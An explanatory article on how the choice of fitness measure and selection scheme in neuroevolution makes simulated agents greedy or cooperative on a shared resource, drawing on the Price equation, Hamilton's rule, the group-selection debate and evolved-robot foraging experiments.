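# How the Choice of Fitness Measure Makes Evolved Agents Selfish or Cooperative

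## Evolving agents that live off a shared resource

An evolutionary algorithm trains computer programs through a process loosely modelled on natural selection. It starts with a batch of random candidates, tests and scores each one, and builds the next batch from slightly altered copies of the high scorers. When the candidates are neural networks that control simulated creatures or robots, known as agents, the method is called neuroevolution. Engineers use it to design robot controllers, and artificial life researchers use it to study how foraging, signalling or cooperation might arise without being programmed in.

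In many of these simulated worlds, several agents eat food that grows back. If the programmer breeds the agents for long life, it seems plausible at first that they could evolve either to grab the food or to share it. An agent that eats more has more in reserve, but one that helps to strip the pasture starves along with its neighbours.

*The Basics*, a chapter of the 2025 textbook *Neuroevolution*, illustrates the effect of the fitness measure with a joke about an ant colony. If every ant has its own network and evolution keeps the fittest ants, the colony fills with "alpha ants who only care about their own well-being". If evolution instead optimises the summed fitness of all the ants, the result is a "Marxist utopia". The chapter offers no experiment for either claim, and the second is too simple because the outcome also depends on which agents compete with one another to be copied. Waibel,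 Keller and Floreano (2009), in *Genetic Team Composition and Level of Selection in the Evolution of Cooperation*, surveyed earlier work on evolving teams and noted that researchers rarely discussed this choice explicitly.

### The evolutionary loop

The foraging experiment in *Incentivising cooperation by judging a group's performance by its weakest member* (Schossau, Shirmohammadi and Hintze, 2025) shows the usual steps for evolving agents that live off a shared resource.

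1. *Random genomes.* A genome is the set of heritable numbers that determines an agent's behaviour, usually the connection weights of its neural network. The experiment begins with 100 random agents.
2. *A run in a shared world.* Four agents start in the corners of a room of 16 by 16 tiles, filled with food, and forage for 100 time steps.
3. *Scoring.* The program counts the food that each agent holds at the end and applies the fitness measure, the rule that turns what happened in the simulation into the score that decides which agents to copy.
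4. *Selection.* The program draws parents from the population, with better odds for higher scores.
5. *Mutation.* Each offspring gets a parent's genome with small random changes. Many programs also mix the genomes of two parents.
6. *The next generation.* The offspring take the place of their parents and the loop returns to step 2, in this case for 50,000 generations.

Behaviour changes over generations because some genomes leave more copies than others. The agents "learn" only in a loose sense, since in the plain version of the loop no agent improves during its life or needs any representation of its score.

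An agent's score depends partly on luck, since one trial may offer easy terrain or generous companions. Researchers usually deal with this by averaging several trials. *The Fundamentals of Neuroevolution*, the textbook's next chapter, gives the example of a simulated two-legged walker on random ground. The best agent averaged 220 to 230 points over 100 test trials when evolution used scores from single trials, and more than 300 when it used the mean of 16. Some researchers give bad trials more weight. *Self-Regulation through Communication in Evolved Neural Agents* (2026) scores agents on survival, with nine tenths of the score coming from the worst of 20 trials and one tenth from the mean. Out of more than 2,000 evolutionary runs, 112 produced an agent that survived all 20 trials in full.

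Step 4 comes in two main forms. Roulette-wheel selection copies agents in proportion to score, so an agent's chance of becoming a parent is its own score divided by the sum of all scores. If nine agents live 80 steps and a tenth lives 120, the tenth has a 120/840 (14.3%) chance at each draw, and each of the others has a 9.5% chance. Under truncation selection, only the top scorers breed. *Energy Costs and Neural Complexity Evolution in Changing Environments* (2025) uses truncation selection with 150 agents. The best 15 become parents, the best two carry over unchanged, and offspring fill the other 148 places.

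The difference matters most when scores are close together. If the tenth agent had lived 81 steps, its chance on the roulette wheel would be 10.1%, against 10.0% for each of the others, whereas a rule that kept only the top scorer would still give it every place. The lecture slides *Evolutionary Computing* list this loss of selection pressure as a known problem with proportional copying, along with the opposite problem, that a single outstanding agent can take over a weak population within a few generations. The scores and the comparisons therefore determine which behavior selection favors, and the copying rule mostly affects how strongly.

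A few simulations use no fitness score. In *Eco-evolutionary Dynamics of Non-episodic Neuroevolution in Large Multi-agent Environments* (Hamon, Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2023), any agent that keeps its energy above a threshold for long enough can reproduce, a rule known as a minimal criterion.

### What the score counts

Survival is about as general a fitness measure as one can choose. *Neuroevolution of Collective Systems*, a later chapter of the same textbook, notes that it puts few constraints on how an agent achieves it, which leaves room for creative solutions but may give evolution too weak a signal. In a world with shared food, eating frugally, hoarding and driving rivals off the pasture all earn the same score if they extend an agent's life by the same number of steps.

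Three fitness measures recur in what follows. Own-lifespan fitness scores an agent by how long it survives itself. Group-average fitness gives every member of a group the mean result of the whole group, its own included. Others-only fitness gives an agent the mean result of the other agents, with its own left out. If L_i is the lifespan of agent i in a group of n, and S is the sum of all n lifespans, the three scores are L_i, S/n and (S − L_i)/(n − 1). For a group of four:

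| Agent | Own-lifespan fitness | Group-average fitness | Others-only fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lives 100 steps | 100 | 60 | 46.7 |
| B, lives 60 steps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| C, lives 60 steps | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| D, lives 20 steps | 20 | 60 | 73.3 |

Within a single group, the others-only ranking is always the reverse of the own-lifespan ranking, because each agent's score is a fixed total minus its own lifespan. Under the group average, A and D both score 60, whatever either of them did. A gets no more credit than the others if it fed them, and D loses no more than its neighbours if it spoiled the pasture. Working out which agent's behaviour caused a group's result is called the credit assignment problem. Waibel and colleagues observe that individual contributions to team tasks are often hard to estimate or even to monitor.

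Researchers have tried many blends of these measures. *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors* (2025) describes one from reinforcement learning, where an agent adjusts its behaviour during its life in response to rewards. The agent receives one point for each living relative, multiplied by the genetic similarity between the two.

### Which agents compete to be copied

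The same lifespans can favor different agents depending on how selection compares them. For example, the group in the table could compete with a rival group whose four members each live 70 steps. Individual selection chooses parents by their individual scores, regardless of group, so agent A, which lives 100 steps, is the best candidate of the eight. Group selection chooses whole groups by their group scores and then draws parents from the chosen groups. The rival group wins by 70 to 60, and if only the winning group breeds, A leaves no offspring.

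The designer also chooses how closely related the members of a group are. Members of a clonal group all carry the same genome, while members of a mixed group are no more alike genetically than random members of the population. Waibel and colleagues combined the two kinds of group with the two kinds of selection and described all four procedures for teams of ten small foraging robots. To fill each place in a mixed group under individual selection, the program draws two parents from anywhere in the old population, combines their genomes and mutates the result. Under group selection, it draws two old teams based on their total scores, picks a random member from each, and combines the genomes of those two members. For clonal groups, the program makes one new genome per team, from two selected individuals or two selected teams, and fills the team with copies of it.

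Clones have the same genes but may behave differently, because they may start in different places and encounter different things. Relatedness, written r, measures how much more alike two agents are genetically than random members of the breeding population. It is 1 for clones and 0 for unrelated agents. Hamilton's rule, covered in the next section, uses r to predict when helping behavior will spread.

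Schossau and colleagues scored both kinds of group the same way. One kind consisted of four randomly drawn agents. For the other, they cloned each agent three times, tested the four copies together, and discarded three, so the group's result counted towards copying only one genome.

The ant joke has a flaw. If there is only one colony and every ant's score is the colony's total, all the ants tie and are copied at random. The total can guide selection only if there are several colonies to compare or some way to trace each ant's contribution. Natural evolution strategies, the method *The Basics* introduces with the joke, provides neither. It weights each candidate by its own score, which raises the total when every candidate runs alone in its own world, as is normal. In a shared colony, this weighting ignores each ant's effect on the others, so the method would keep breeding alpha ants.

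An experiment can also keep the comparison fixed and vary the score. In *Cooperation guides evolution in a minimal model of biological evolution* (2025), 100 agents live in groups of four, and in each generation descendants of the best group replace the worst. The model runs once with groups scored by the sum of their members' fitness and once with groups scored by their fittest member alone. Whole worlds can also compete. In *Using Transformers for Teaching and Learning via Symbolic Distillation* (2026), grass-eating agents reproduce without any score, but an outer evolutionary loop tunes the settings of their world and scores each world by the sum of its inhabitants' cubed lifetimes. Cubing heavily favours long lives, so one agent living 200 steps counts as much as eight living 100.

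### Four outcomes

Four results of such experiments are worth following separately.

Self-preservation is behaviour that prolongs the agent's own existence, whether or not it harms others. Waibel and colleagues define cooperation as behaviour that raises the fitness of other agents, and altruism as cooperation that also lowers the agent's own fitness. Both terms describe effects, not motives. The resource stock is the amount of food left, and population survival is whether any agents are still alive.

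An agent's lifespan, its population's persistence and the condition of the pasture are separate outcomes, though people often group them under the word "survival". For example, an agent may live a long time while its population is dying out, and a population may persist for a long time on a pasture that stays close to ruin.

### The tragedy of the commons, with numbers

The stock of food, R, grows by gR(1 − R/K) in each step, where K = 1000 units is the most the pasture can hold and g = 0.4 is the growth rate. The food regrows slowly when the pasture is nearly empty, because little is left to spread, and stops growing when the pasture is full. Growth peaks at 100 units per step when R is 500.

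Ten agents live on this pasture. If each takes 8 units per step, a full stock shrinks until regrowth matches the total take of 80, and settles at about 724. If one agent takes 12 while the others stay at 8, the stock settles at 700. The greedy agent eats 50% more than its neighbours, who still get their 8 units and see no noticeable loss.

Garrett Hardin's argument in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968) depends on this asymmetry. Hardin imagined herdsmen sharing an open pasture. A herdsman who adds one more animal gains nearly +1, the whole proceeds of the animal, but bears only a fraction of the −1 loss from the extra grazing, since all the herdsmen share the damage. Each herdsman therefore keeps adding animals. The biological model in *Evolutionary foundations of cooperation and group cohesion* (2011) separates the same two quantities, an individual's share of the local resource and the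 long-term value of that resource, which declines as the whole group becomes more competitive. On the pasture above, the greedy agent's share of the food rises from 10% to 14.3%, while the stock falls by about 3%.

The trouble comes when others do the same.

| Agents taking 12 | Total take per step | What happens to a full stock |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | settles at about 724 |
| 1 | 84 | settles at 700 |
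| 3 | 92 | settles at about 641 |
| 5 | 100 | sinks towards 500 |
| 6 | 104 | runs out at step 69 |
| 10 | 120 | runs out at step 26 |

The sixth greedy agent adds only as much to the total take as the first did, but it pushes that total past 100, the most the pasture can regrow in one step. With all ten taking 12, the stock stands at 880 after one step, 665 after five, 538 after ten and 310 after twenty. It then falls quickly, to 129 after step 24 and 54 after step 25, and in step 26 the agents try to take 120 units but only 75 are left. The pasture would recover if all ten went back to 8 units after step 20, but not if they waited one more step, because the stock would then be just below 276.4, the level under which the pasture regrows less than the 80 units they would take each step.

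Suppose each agent burns 6 units per step, stores the rest, and dies when it has nothing left. Ten moderate agents never starve. With six greedy agents and four moderate ones, the food runs out at step 69, by which time a greedy agent has stored about 400 units and a moderate one fewer than 140. The moderate agents last until about step 91 and the greedy ones until about step 137. Individual selection on own-lifespan fitness then favours the greedy genomes, even though the greedy agents caused the food to run out. This selection for long life ends up shortening lifespans, because once all ten agents are greedy, the food runs out at step 26 and every agent is dead soon after step 51.

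Two details of the example also apply to real experiments. The first is that lifespan doesn't reward greed until enough agents are greedy. With five or fewer greedy agents, nobody starves, so the lifespan scores tie and greed can spread only by chance. Greed becomes an advantage once there are six. A score that counted food would favour greed from the first greedy agent. The second is that the length of the run matters. If the programmer had stopped every run at step 50, all the agents would still have been alive and their lifespan scores would have been equal.

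Rankin, Bargum and Kokko (2007), in *The Tragedy of the Commons in Evolutionary Biology*, distinguish a collapsing tragedy, in which selfish behaviour makes the resource vanish, from a component tragedy, in which it lowers the group's average success but the group persists. Evolutionary suicide occurs when a population adapts in a way that destroys its own means of persisting. According to *Cannibalism prevents evolutionary suicide of ontogenetic omnivores in life‐history intraguild predation systems*, a common route to it in models is a fold bifurcation, a tipping point at which a stable state meets an unstable one and both disappear. This happens in the pasture as the total take rises from 80 to 100. The stable stock of 724 and the point of no return at 276 move towards each other until they meet at 500 and disappear.

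*Tragedy of the commons in the chemostat* models microbes in a continuously fed tank. Cooperators make an enzyme that turns raw nutrient into food, and cheaters eat the food without making the enzyme. The paper proves that cooperators can persist alone, but that adding even a tiny number of cheaters makes the ratio of cooperators to cheaters fall continuously until too little enzyme remains and both die out. Selection among individuals depends on relative success, and the cheaters do better than the cooperators right up to the collapse, so nothing in the process slows them down.

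Real groups often avoid overusing a shared resource. Chaturvedi, El-Gazzar and van Gerven (2026), in *Role Differentiation in a Coupled Resource Ecology under Multi-Level Selection*, describe groups whose members take different roles and use different resources, but they consider it an open question how such coordination arises when individuals compete to reproduce. Rankin and colleagues list other factors that can prevent overuse, including kinship, policing and diminishing returns from greed. Kinship is the one an experimenter can set directly, by filling a group with clones.

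## What each fitness measure rewards, in theory

The three fitness measures favour the same behaviour in a group of clones but can favour opposite behaviours in a group of strangers. Biologists developed the theory that explains this difference. They wanted to understand why animals help one another even when helping harms the helper.

Biologists define an organism's fitness as the number of offspring it leaves, and the theory below uses that definition rather than a score. The difference hardly matters under roulette-wheel selection, where an agent's expected number of offspring is proportional to its score. It matters more under truncation selection, where only the top scorers reproduce. If the score is lifespan, a trait that raises the average but makes very long lives rarer can be selected against.

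### The Price equation

George Price trained as a chemist and came to evolutionary theory late. His equation, first published in 1970, describes how the average of any measurable trait changes from one generation to the next. In the notation of Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, slightly simplified, it reads:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is an agent's value for the trait, z̄ is the population average, and w is the number of copies the agent leaves divided by the average number. The first term in Price's equation represents selection. It is the covariance between w and z, which is positive if agents with more of the trait tend to leave more copies. The second term is the average difference between offspring and parent, with each parent weighted by its number of copies. It includes the effects of mutation and anything else that makes offspring differ from their parents.

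In the earlier example of roulette-wheel selection, nine agents live 80 steps and the tenth lives 120. If only the tenth hoards food, z is 1 for that agent and 0 for the rest. Its w is 120/84, or 1.43. The covariance of w and z is 0.043, so the expected share of hoarders rises from 10% to 14.3%. If mutation removes the habit from a tenth of the hoarder's offspring, the second term is −0.014 and the share rises only to 12.9%.

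The equation follows from the definitions of its terms, so it holds for any population, including one of neural networks. For the same reason, it can't predict anything until someone supplies the numbers. Some critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that the team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that a child learning the game needs exactly that explanation. The equation defines selection, but predicting what will happen in a particular case requires a model of that case.

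It also gives a simple test for the direction of selection. The covariance equals the variance of the trait multiplied by the slope of the best-fitting straight line through a plot of copies against trait. If the line slopes upwards, selection favours the trait. Gardner stresses that this is true even if the points lie far from the line.

### Hamilton's rule

W. D. Hamilton published his rule for the evolution of altruism in 1964. If an act costs the actor c and gives others b, selection favours it when

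rb > c

where r is the relatedness between the actor and those it helps. Floreano, Mitri and colleagues, in *Evolution of Altruistic Robots*, repeat an illustration that goes back to the biologist J. B. S. Haldane. Full brothers have r = 1/2, so giving up one's life for a brother pays, in evolutionary terms, only if it more than doubles what he would otherwise pass on. For a cousin, with r = 1/8, the benefit must be more than eight times the cost.

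The rule follows from the slope in the Price equation. An agent that performs the act loses c in fitness. Its partner is more likely than average to perform the act, by an amount r, and a partner that does so adds b to the agent's fitness. The slope is therefore rb − c. In this derivation, r is the slope of the partner's genes plotted against the agent's own, so it can be negative as well as positive.

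Biernaskie (2022), in *Kin selection theory and the design of cooperative crops*, describes two ways to read the term rb. In the more familiar reading, the actor's genes gain because it helps relatives that carry copies of them. In the other, an altruist gains from the help it receives, because its relatives tend to be altruists too. The second reading suits evolving agents better, since a score usually records what happened to an agent rather than what it did for others. Both readings give the same answer, and neither requires agents to recognise their relatives, as long as the benefits fall on relatives more often than by chance.

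Hamilton's original rule assumes that costs and benefits add up and that each mutation has a small effect. Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, found that it correctly predicted when simulated robots would evolve altruism even though many mutations had large effects. According to van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, there is consensus that the rule works when effects are linear and independent. In other cases it is still true as an identity, but its coefficients can mean little, and longer rules with extra terms are needed. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, describes the theory for those cases as still being developed.

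### One costly act under three scores

Hamilton's rule applies to own-lifespan fitness. The other two measures need their own versions of the rule. The derivation here is original, although animal breeders use closely related formulas.

Suppose an agent in a group of n can perform an act, such as leaving some food uneaten, that shortens its own life by c steps and lengthens the lives of the other n − 1 agents by b steps in total, shared equally. Assume the effects are additive, so each act changes lifespans by the same amounts however many other agents perform it. An agent that performs the act has, on average, (n − 1)r more groupmates that also perform it than an agent that doesn't. The important quantity is how much higher its score is as a result.

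- *Own-lifespan fitness.* The agent loses c steps. The extra acts by its groupmates, (n − 1)r of them, bring it b/(n − 1) steps each. The difference is **rb − c**.
- *Group-average fitness.* Every act raises the group's total by b − c and its mean by (b − c)/n. The agent's own act counts once and the extra acts count (n − 1)r times, so the difference is **(b − c)(1 + (n − 1)r)/n**.
- *Others-only fitness.* The agent's own act raises the mean of the others by b/(n − 1). When a groupmate performs the act, that groupmate loses c, and the n − 2 agents that are neither the actor nor the one being scored gain b/(n − 1) each. With (n − 1)r such acts, averaged over n − 1 agents, the difference is **b/(n − 1) + r[b(n − 2)/(n − 1) − c]**.

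A positive result means that selection favours the act. The table gives the results for two acts in groups of five agents. The actor loses 2 steps in each act. The first act gives the other four agents 8 steps in total, and the second gives nobody any steps.

| Act and group | Own-lifespan fitness | Group-average fitness | Others-only fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful act, random groups from a large population (r = 0) | −2 | 1.2 | 2 |
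| Useful act, whole breeding population in one world (r = −1/4) | −4 | 0 | 1 |
| Useful act, clones (r = 1) | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Pointless sacrifice, random groups (r = 0) | −2 | −0.4 | 0 |
| Pointless sacrifice, one world (r = −1/4) | −2 | 0 | +0.5 |
| Pointless sacrifice, clones (r = 1) | −2 | −2 | −2 |

The numbers for the useful act also apply to greed, with the signs reversed. An agent that gains 2 steps by taking 8 from its neighbours does well under own-lifespan fitness unless it lives among clones.

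In a group of clones, all three formulas reduce to b − c, because every member performs the act and so loses 2 steps and receives 8. A programmer who tests clonal groups against one another can therefore choose a measure on practical grounds, such as how much luck affects the score.

Among strangers, own-lifespan fitness leaves out b, so selection works against any act that shortens the actor's life, however much it helps the others. Group-average fitness favours an act whenever b exceeds c. Others-only fitness leaves out c, so an agent improves its score by giving up 50 steps of life to give its neighbours 1 step between them. Starving on the first step doesn't lower an agent's score even if it helps nobody, and on a shared pasture it would usually raise the score, because the others can eat what the agent leaves. If all the agents evolve to starve themselves, the average lifespan collapses,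 and others-only fitness among strangers does nothing to prevent this as long as each sacrifice still helps somebody.

Group-average fitness avoids that problem but gives a weaker signal. The useful act raises the group's total by 6 steps, but it raises the score that decides whether the actor is copied by only 1.2. In a group of 50 strangers, it would raise that score by only 0.12 steps, and the score would still depend on what the actor's 49 groupmates did, which is the credit assignment problem.

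The additivity assumption fails on the pasture described earlier, where the first greedy agent shortened nobody's life but the sixth ruined the whole group. The formulas still apply to a small change from a given starting point, but b and c depend on what the other agents do.

### Selection between groups and within them

The Price equation can also split selection into a part that acts between groups and a part that acts within them. The between-group part is the covariance between each group's average trait and its average fitness. The within-group part is the covariance among the members of a group, averaged over all the groups. For the useful act in random groups of five, the split looks like this:

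| Fitness measure | Between groups | Within groups | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own-lifespan | 1.2 | −3.2 | −2 |
| Group-average | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Others-only | 1.2 | 0.8 | 2 |

The first column is the same for all three measures because they always give a group the same average score. A group in which everyone performs the act lives 6 steps longer on average than a group in which nobody does. When groups of five form at random, a fifth of the variation in the trait lies between groups, and a fifth of 6 is 1.2. Within a group, an agent that performs the act lives 4 steps less than one that doesn't. The other four fifths of the variation lies within groups, and four fifths of −4 is −3.2.

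Group-average fitness removes the within-group part, because all members of a group have the same fitness. Others-only fitness reverses the sign of that part and divides it by n − 1, which turns −3.2 into 0.8. In clonal groups, all the variation is between groups, so the three measures agree.

If the whole breeding population lives in one world, there is no other group to compare it with, so only the within-group part remains. This explains the negative relatedness in the table. *Kin discrimination, negative relatedness, and how to distinguish between selfishness and spite* (Patel, West and Biernaskie, 2020) explains that if relatedness is measured against a population of N that includes the agent itself, everyone else must be slightly less similar to the agent than average, with r = −1/(N − 1). For five agents, r is −1/4. For groups of four drawn from a population of 100, it is −1/99, which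 is close enough to zero to ignore.

When one of the five agents in a world performs the useful act, it lives 2 steps less and each of the others lives 2 steps more, so its own-lifespan score falls 4 behind theirs. Under the group average, all five get the same score. Under others-only fitness, the actor's score rises by 2, because each of its neighbours gains 2 steps, while a neighbour's score rises by only 1, because its average includes the actor's loss. With the pointless sacrifice, which benefits nobody, the actor's score doesn't change but each neighbour's falls by 0.5, so the actor gets ahead by harming itself.

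Own-lifespan fitness has a matching defect in a single world, where it rewards agents for harming rivals. Suppose that five agents would each live 60 steps, and one of them gives up a step of its own life to take two steps from each of the others. Its chance of selection on the roulette wheel rises from 20% to 59/291, or 20.3%, although every agent dies sooner. Biologists have often called such behaviour spiteful, but Patel and colleagues argue that it is selfish, because the actor gains from the weaker competition. In a model of animals competing for land, they find that the favoured territory size is inversely proportional to population size, so halving the population doubles the territory each animal tries to hold.

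### Blending the measures

Animal breeders face the same choice of score with hens and pigs, which share cages and pens. *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare* (Ellen, Rodenburg and colleagues, 2014) describes a general index that adds the animal's own result to g times the sum of its groupmates' results. If g is 0, the index is own-lifespan fitness. If g is 1, it is the group total, which ranks agents the same way as the group average. As g becomes very large, the index approaches others-only fitness.

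When groupmates are strangers, the index favours the act above if gb > c, which is Hamilton's rule with g in place of r. If a programmer gives each neighbour's lifespan a quarter of the weight of the agent's own, the act has the same break-even point among strangers as it has among half-siblings (r = 1/4) under own-lifespan fitness.

In a single world, no value of g rewards agents for making everyone better off. The advantage of performing the act there is (g − 1)(c + b/(n − 1)), where the second bracket is the gap in lifespan that the act opens between the actor and each of its neighbours. Selection therefore favours outliving the neighbours when g is below 1, whether by living longer or by shortening their lives, and favours being outlived by them when g is above 1. The group's net gain or loss, b − c, doesn't appear in the formula. Rewarding agents for it requires comparing several worlds,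 or some other way of scoring each agent by its effects.

The breeders' results bear out the role of relatedness. In crossbred laying hens, those that live longest tend to do so at the expense of their cagemates, some of which they peck to death. Ellen and colleagues calculated what one generation of selection would do to survival time in these birds:

| Cagemates | Selecting individual hens | Selecting whole groups |
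|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | −8.1 days | +10.5 days |
| Half-siblings (r = 0.25) | 0.0 days | +17.5 days |
| Full siblings (r = 0.5) | +8.1 days | +24.1 days |

Breeding from the longest-lived hens in cages of strangers would shorten the lives of the next generation. The response to selection crosses zero at r = 0.25, as it would for an act with b = 4c.

Those figures are predictions, but breeders have seen similar effects in live animals. Ellen and colleagues describe an experiment in which breeders kept families of hens in cages of nine and selected or rejected each family as a unit. Mortality fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth, about the same as for unselected hens that lived alone. In another experiment on flour beetles, selecting individuals to increase population size made the next generation's population smaller. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups*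 reports a direct test of the effect of relatedness in Japanese quail, which researchers bred for body weight in pens of either relatives or unrelated birds. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family pens. In the mixed pens it rose by 0.13 grams, too little to distinguish from zero. The two treatments differed in more than kinship, however, because the breeding-value calculation gave pen-mates' weights some influence in the family pens, equivalent to a g of about 0.23, and none in the mixed pens.

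### When own-lifespan fitness favours restraint

Own-lifespan fitness can favour restraint among strangers. An agent that ruins its own pasture also shortens its own life, and if few neighbours share the damage, that loss may outweigh the gain from greed. When it does, restraint benefits the actor overall, so c in the formula is negative.

Biernaskie uses a simple model by the biologist Steven Frank to show the effect of group size. An individual's success is (x/y)(1 − y), where x is its own competitiveness, from 0 to 1, and y is the average for its group, itself included. As before, the first factor is its share of the resource and the second is the group's productivity. Selection settles at a competitiveness of 1 − R, where R is the average relatedness of an individual to its whole group, counting itself as 1. Among n strangers, R is 1/n. Pairs therefore settle at 0.5 and keep half of their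 potential productivity, while groups of five keep a fifth and groups of ten keep a tenth. Clones have an R of 1, so they keep all of theirs.

The number of agents in each world matters, not the number in the whole population. With five agents in each of many worlds, R is 1/5. If those five are the entire breeding population, R is 0 and the formula gives full competitiveness and no productivity, which agrees with Patel and colleagues' result that small populations favour harm.

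A smaller version of the pasture shows how this works with lifespans. It is a fifth of the size, with room for 200 units of food, and holds two agents instead of ten. As before, a moderate agent takes 8 units per step, a greedy one takes 12, and each burns 6. Two moderate agents live indefinitely. If one is greedy, the stock sinks towards 100 units, where regrowth just matches the total take of 20, and both survive. If both are greedy, the food runs out at step 26 and they die soon after step 51. An agent therefore needs restraint to survive only if its partner is greedy. With many such pairs and a long enough run, own-lifespan fitness favours restraint, but only just. The mixed pair has no margin, so a single bad season would make the pasture collapse.

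In the original group of ten, one agent rarely makes that much difference. If exactly five of its neighbours are greedy, its restraint still saves the group, and it would die at about step 137 if it became greedy too. If all nine are greedy, its restraint only delays the end of the food from step 26 to step 30. It would die at about step 40, having stored little, whereas by being greedy it would have lasted until about step 51. Own-lifespan fitness can therefore preserve whichever behaviour most of the population already shows, so the outcome depends partly on how the random genomes at the start behave.

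This affects the score only if the run is long enough. With ten greedy agents, a run of 20 steps ends before the collapse at step 26, so greedy and moderate agents get the same lifespan score. Scoring stored food instead, to strengthen the signal, makes the result worse. By step 20 a greedy agent has stored 120 units and a moderate one 40, so selection strongly favours the behaviour that will soon ruin the pasture. Even a run of 30 steps is too short for lifespan scores to differ, because the agents are still living on their stores.

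Diseases present the same problem, with hosts in place of pasture. *R*₀ is the number of new infections that one infected host causes in a population with no immunity. *Limited role of spatial self-structuring in emergent trade-offs during pathogen evolution* (2018) cites work on spatial models in which maximising *R*₀ fails in the long run and different strategies succeed at different times. The paper itself adds that when a pathogen jumps to a new host, a strain that is too virulent can only infect in bursts that kill off the local hosts and then the pathogen itself.

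Spatial models also show a limit of the Price equation as a forecasting tool. *Eco-Evolutionary Feedback in Host–Pathogen Spatial Dynamics* (2011) argues that when consumers change the local conditions their descendants inherit, it is fruitless to work out a genotype's fitness from its change in frequency over one generation. The equation remains correct for every generation, but a trait that spreads in one generation may leave its carriers' offspring with depleted surroundings. Many neuroevolution programs avoid this complication by starting each generation in a fresh environment, so selection is unaffected by damage that would have appeared after the generation's last step.

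### The dispute over group selection

Biologists have argued since the 1960s about how often selection between groups matters in nature. Before then, according to *Kin and multilevel selection in social evolution*, many biologists didn't clearly distinguish levels of selection, and some assumed that selection among groups would easily prevail over selection among individuals. One well-known proposal was that predators limit their own breeding to avoid exhausting their prey. V. C. Wynne-Edwards, its best-known advocate, made the case for such group-level adaptations in 1962.

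The classic objection is that restrained predators share the benefit of their restraint with unrestrained ones. If some foxes raise fewer cubs, the spared rabbits feed any fox in the area, including the offspring of foxes that breed without restraint. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) lists the conditions that early models required for group selection to win anyway: small groups, little migration, high relatedness within groups, and whole groups that die out or reproduce at different rates. Otherwise, selfish individuals invade the altruistic groups.

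*The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, an essay on the site Read the Sequences, describes a simulation that shows how narrow these conditions can be. Altruists and selfish individuals coexist when altruism reduces an individual's fitness by 3%, a group made up entirely of altruists does twice as well as an entirely selfish one, each group has 25 members, and migrants from other groups replace 20% of deaths. Selfishness takes over completely if either the group size doubles to 50 or the fitness loss rises to 6%. If the loss exceeds 10%, altruism can survive only if groups have no more than about five members. The essay also gives the general condition, again Hamilton's rule, that c/b must be smaller than the average relatedness between neighbours.

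Floreano and colleagues mention a further objection, that mutations in individuals are more common than changes to whole colonies, so selection has more variation to act on within colonies than between them. Defenders reply that colonies have evolved features that reduce internal conflict, such as lower mutation rates in their cells or individuals.

In multilevel selection theory, the modern defence of group selection, selfish individuals usually do better than altruists within a group, but groups with more altruists can outdo other groups by enough to compensate. Which effect is stronger varies from case to case. *Rethinking the theoretical foundation of sociobiology* (2007) argues that this more careful formulation, together with later research, has revived group selection. On this view, group selection should be included in the calculation even though the models of the 1960s showed that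 it is sometimes weak.

Gardner argues that the Price equation largely settles the dispute between kin selection and multilevel selection. Hamilton's kin selection approach splits selection into an act's effects on the actor and on its relatives, the multilevel approach splits it into parts between and within groups, and the two always give the same total. Under own-lifespan fitness, for example, the useful act among strangers comes to −2 both as rb − c in Hamilton's approach and as 1.2 − 3.2 in the multilevel approach. Gardner concludes that biologists spent decades arguing over nothing. Yet *Multilevel Selection in the Margins*, a review of undergraduate textbooks, reports that the books still often present kin selection as an alternative to multilevel selection.

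Martins and Nomura, who reviewed 94 studies, think the equivalence leaves many questions open. Two formulas can give the same total without identifying the same causes. The between-group term is positive whether a group does well because of how its members interact or because it contains individuals who would have done well anywhere. Researchers also mean different things by "unit of selection". Some mean the entities that succeed or fail as wholes, and others mean the entities that end up with adaptations.

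The second sense is much harder to meet. *The genetical theory of multilevel selection* (Gardner, 2015) argues that groups come to look designed for their own success only if there is almost no selection within them, as in groups of clones. Some selection between groups isn't enough, because selection within them may still favour traits that harm the group.

The programmer of an evolutionary algorithm can create these conditions, even if they are rare in nature, by fixing the group size, forbidding migration, filling each group with clones or giving all its members the same score. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Wade did something similar with live animals by repeatedly selecting populations of flour beetles for low numbers of adults. The number of adults fell, as group selection theory predicts. But according to *The Tragedy of Group Selectionism*, the beetles had started eating one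 another's eggs and larvae, especially the female larvae, instead of evolving to breed less as Wynne-Edwards's predators were supposed to.

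## Experiments comparing individual and group selection

In theory, the choice between individual and group selection shouldn't matter for groups of clones but should matter a great deal for groups of unrelated agents. Waibel and colleagues tested both predictions by evolving simulated robots in clonal and mixed groups, under individual and group selection, on three tasks that require different amounts of cooperation.

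### Ten robots and two sizes of token

The simulated robots are modelled on real two-wheeled robots about the size of two stacked sugar cubes. Ten of them share a square arena 50 cm across and score points by moving tokens into a strip along one wall. One robot can move a small token, but moving a large one takes at least two robots. Each robot has five infrared sensors, a simple camera and a neural network with three hidden neurons. A 256-bit genome encodes the network's 32 connection weights.

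- *Solo foraging.* The arena holds six small tokens. Each earns 1 point for the robot that delivers it.
- *Cooperative foraging.* The arena holds four large tokens. Each earns 1 point for every robot in the group, including those that didn't help.
- *Costly cooperation.* The arena holds six small tokens and four large ones, with the same rewards as before.

The scores count deliveries instead of lifespan, and no robot can die. In the costly task, a large token is worth 10 points to the group and a small one is worth 1. But a robot receives its point for a large token whether or not it helps, so while it helps, a teammate can get ahead by collecting small tokens.

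For each task, the researchers ran all four combinations of group type and selection 20 times each, for a total of 240 runs. Every run had 100 groups of ten robots and lasted 300 generations. In each generation, every group went through ten three-minute trials from random starting positions, and the program averaged the scores. After the last generation, the researchers retested the best group from each run 1,000 times.

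| Task | Clonal groups, either kind of selection | Mixed groups, individual selection | Mixed groups, group selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solo foraging | good | best | worst |
| Cooperative foraging | best | lower | lower |
| Costly cooperation | best, favouring large tokens | lower, favouring small tokens | lower, favouring large tokens |

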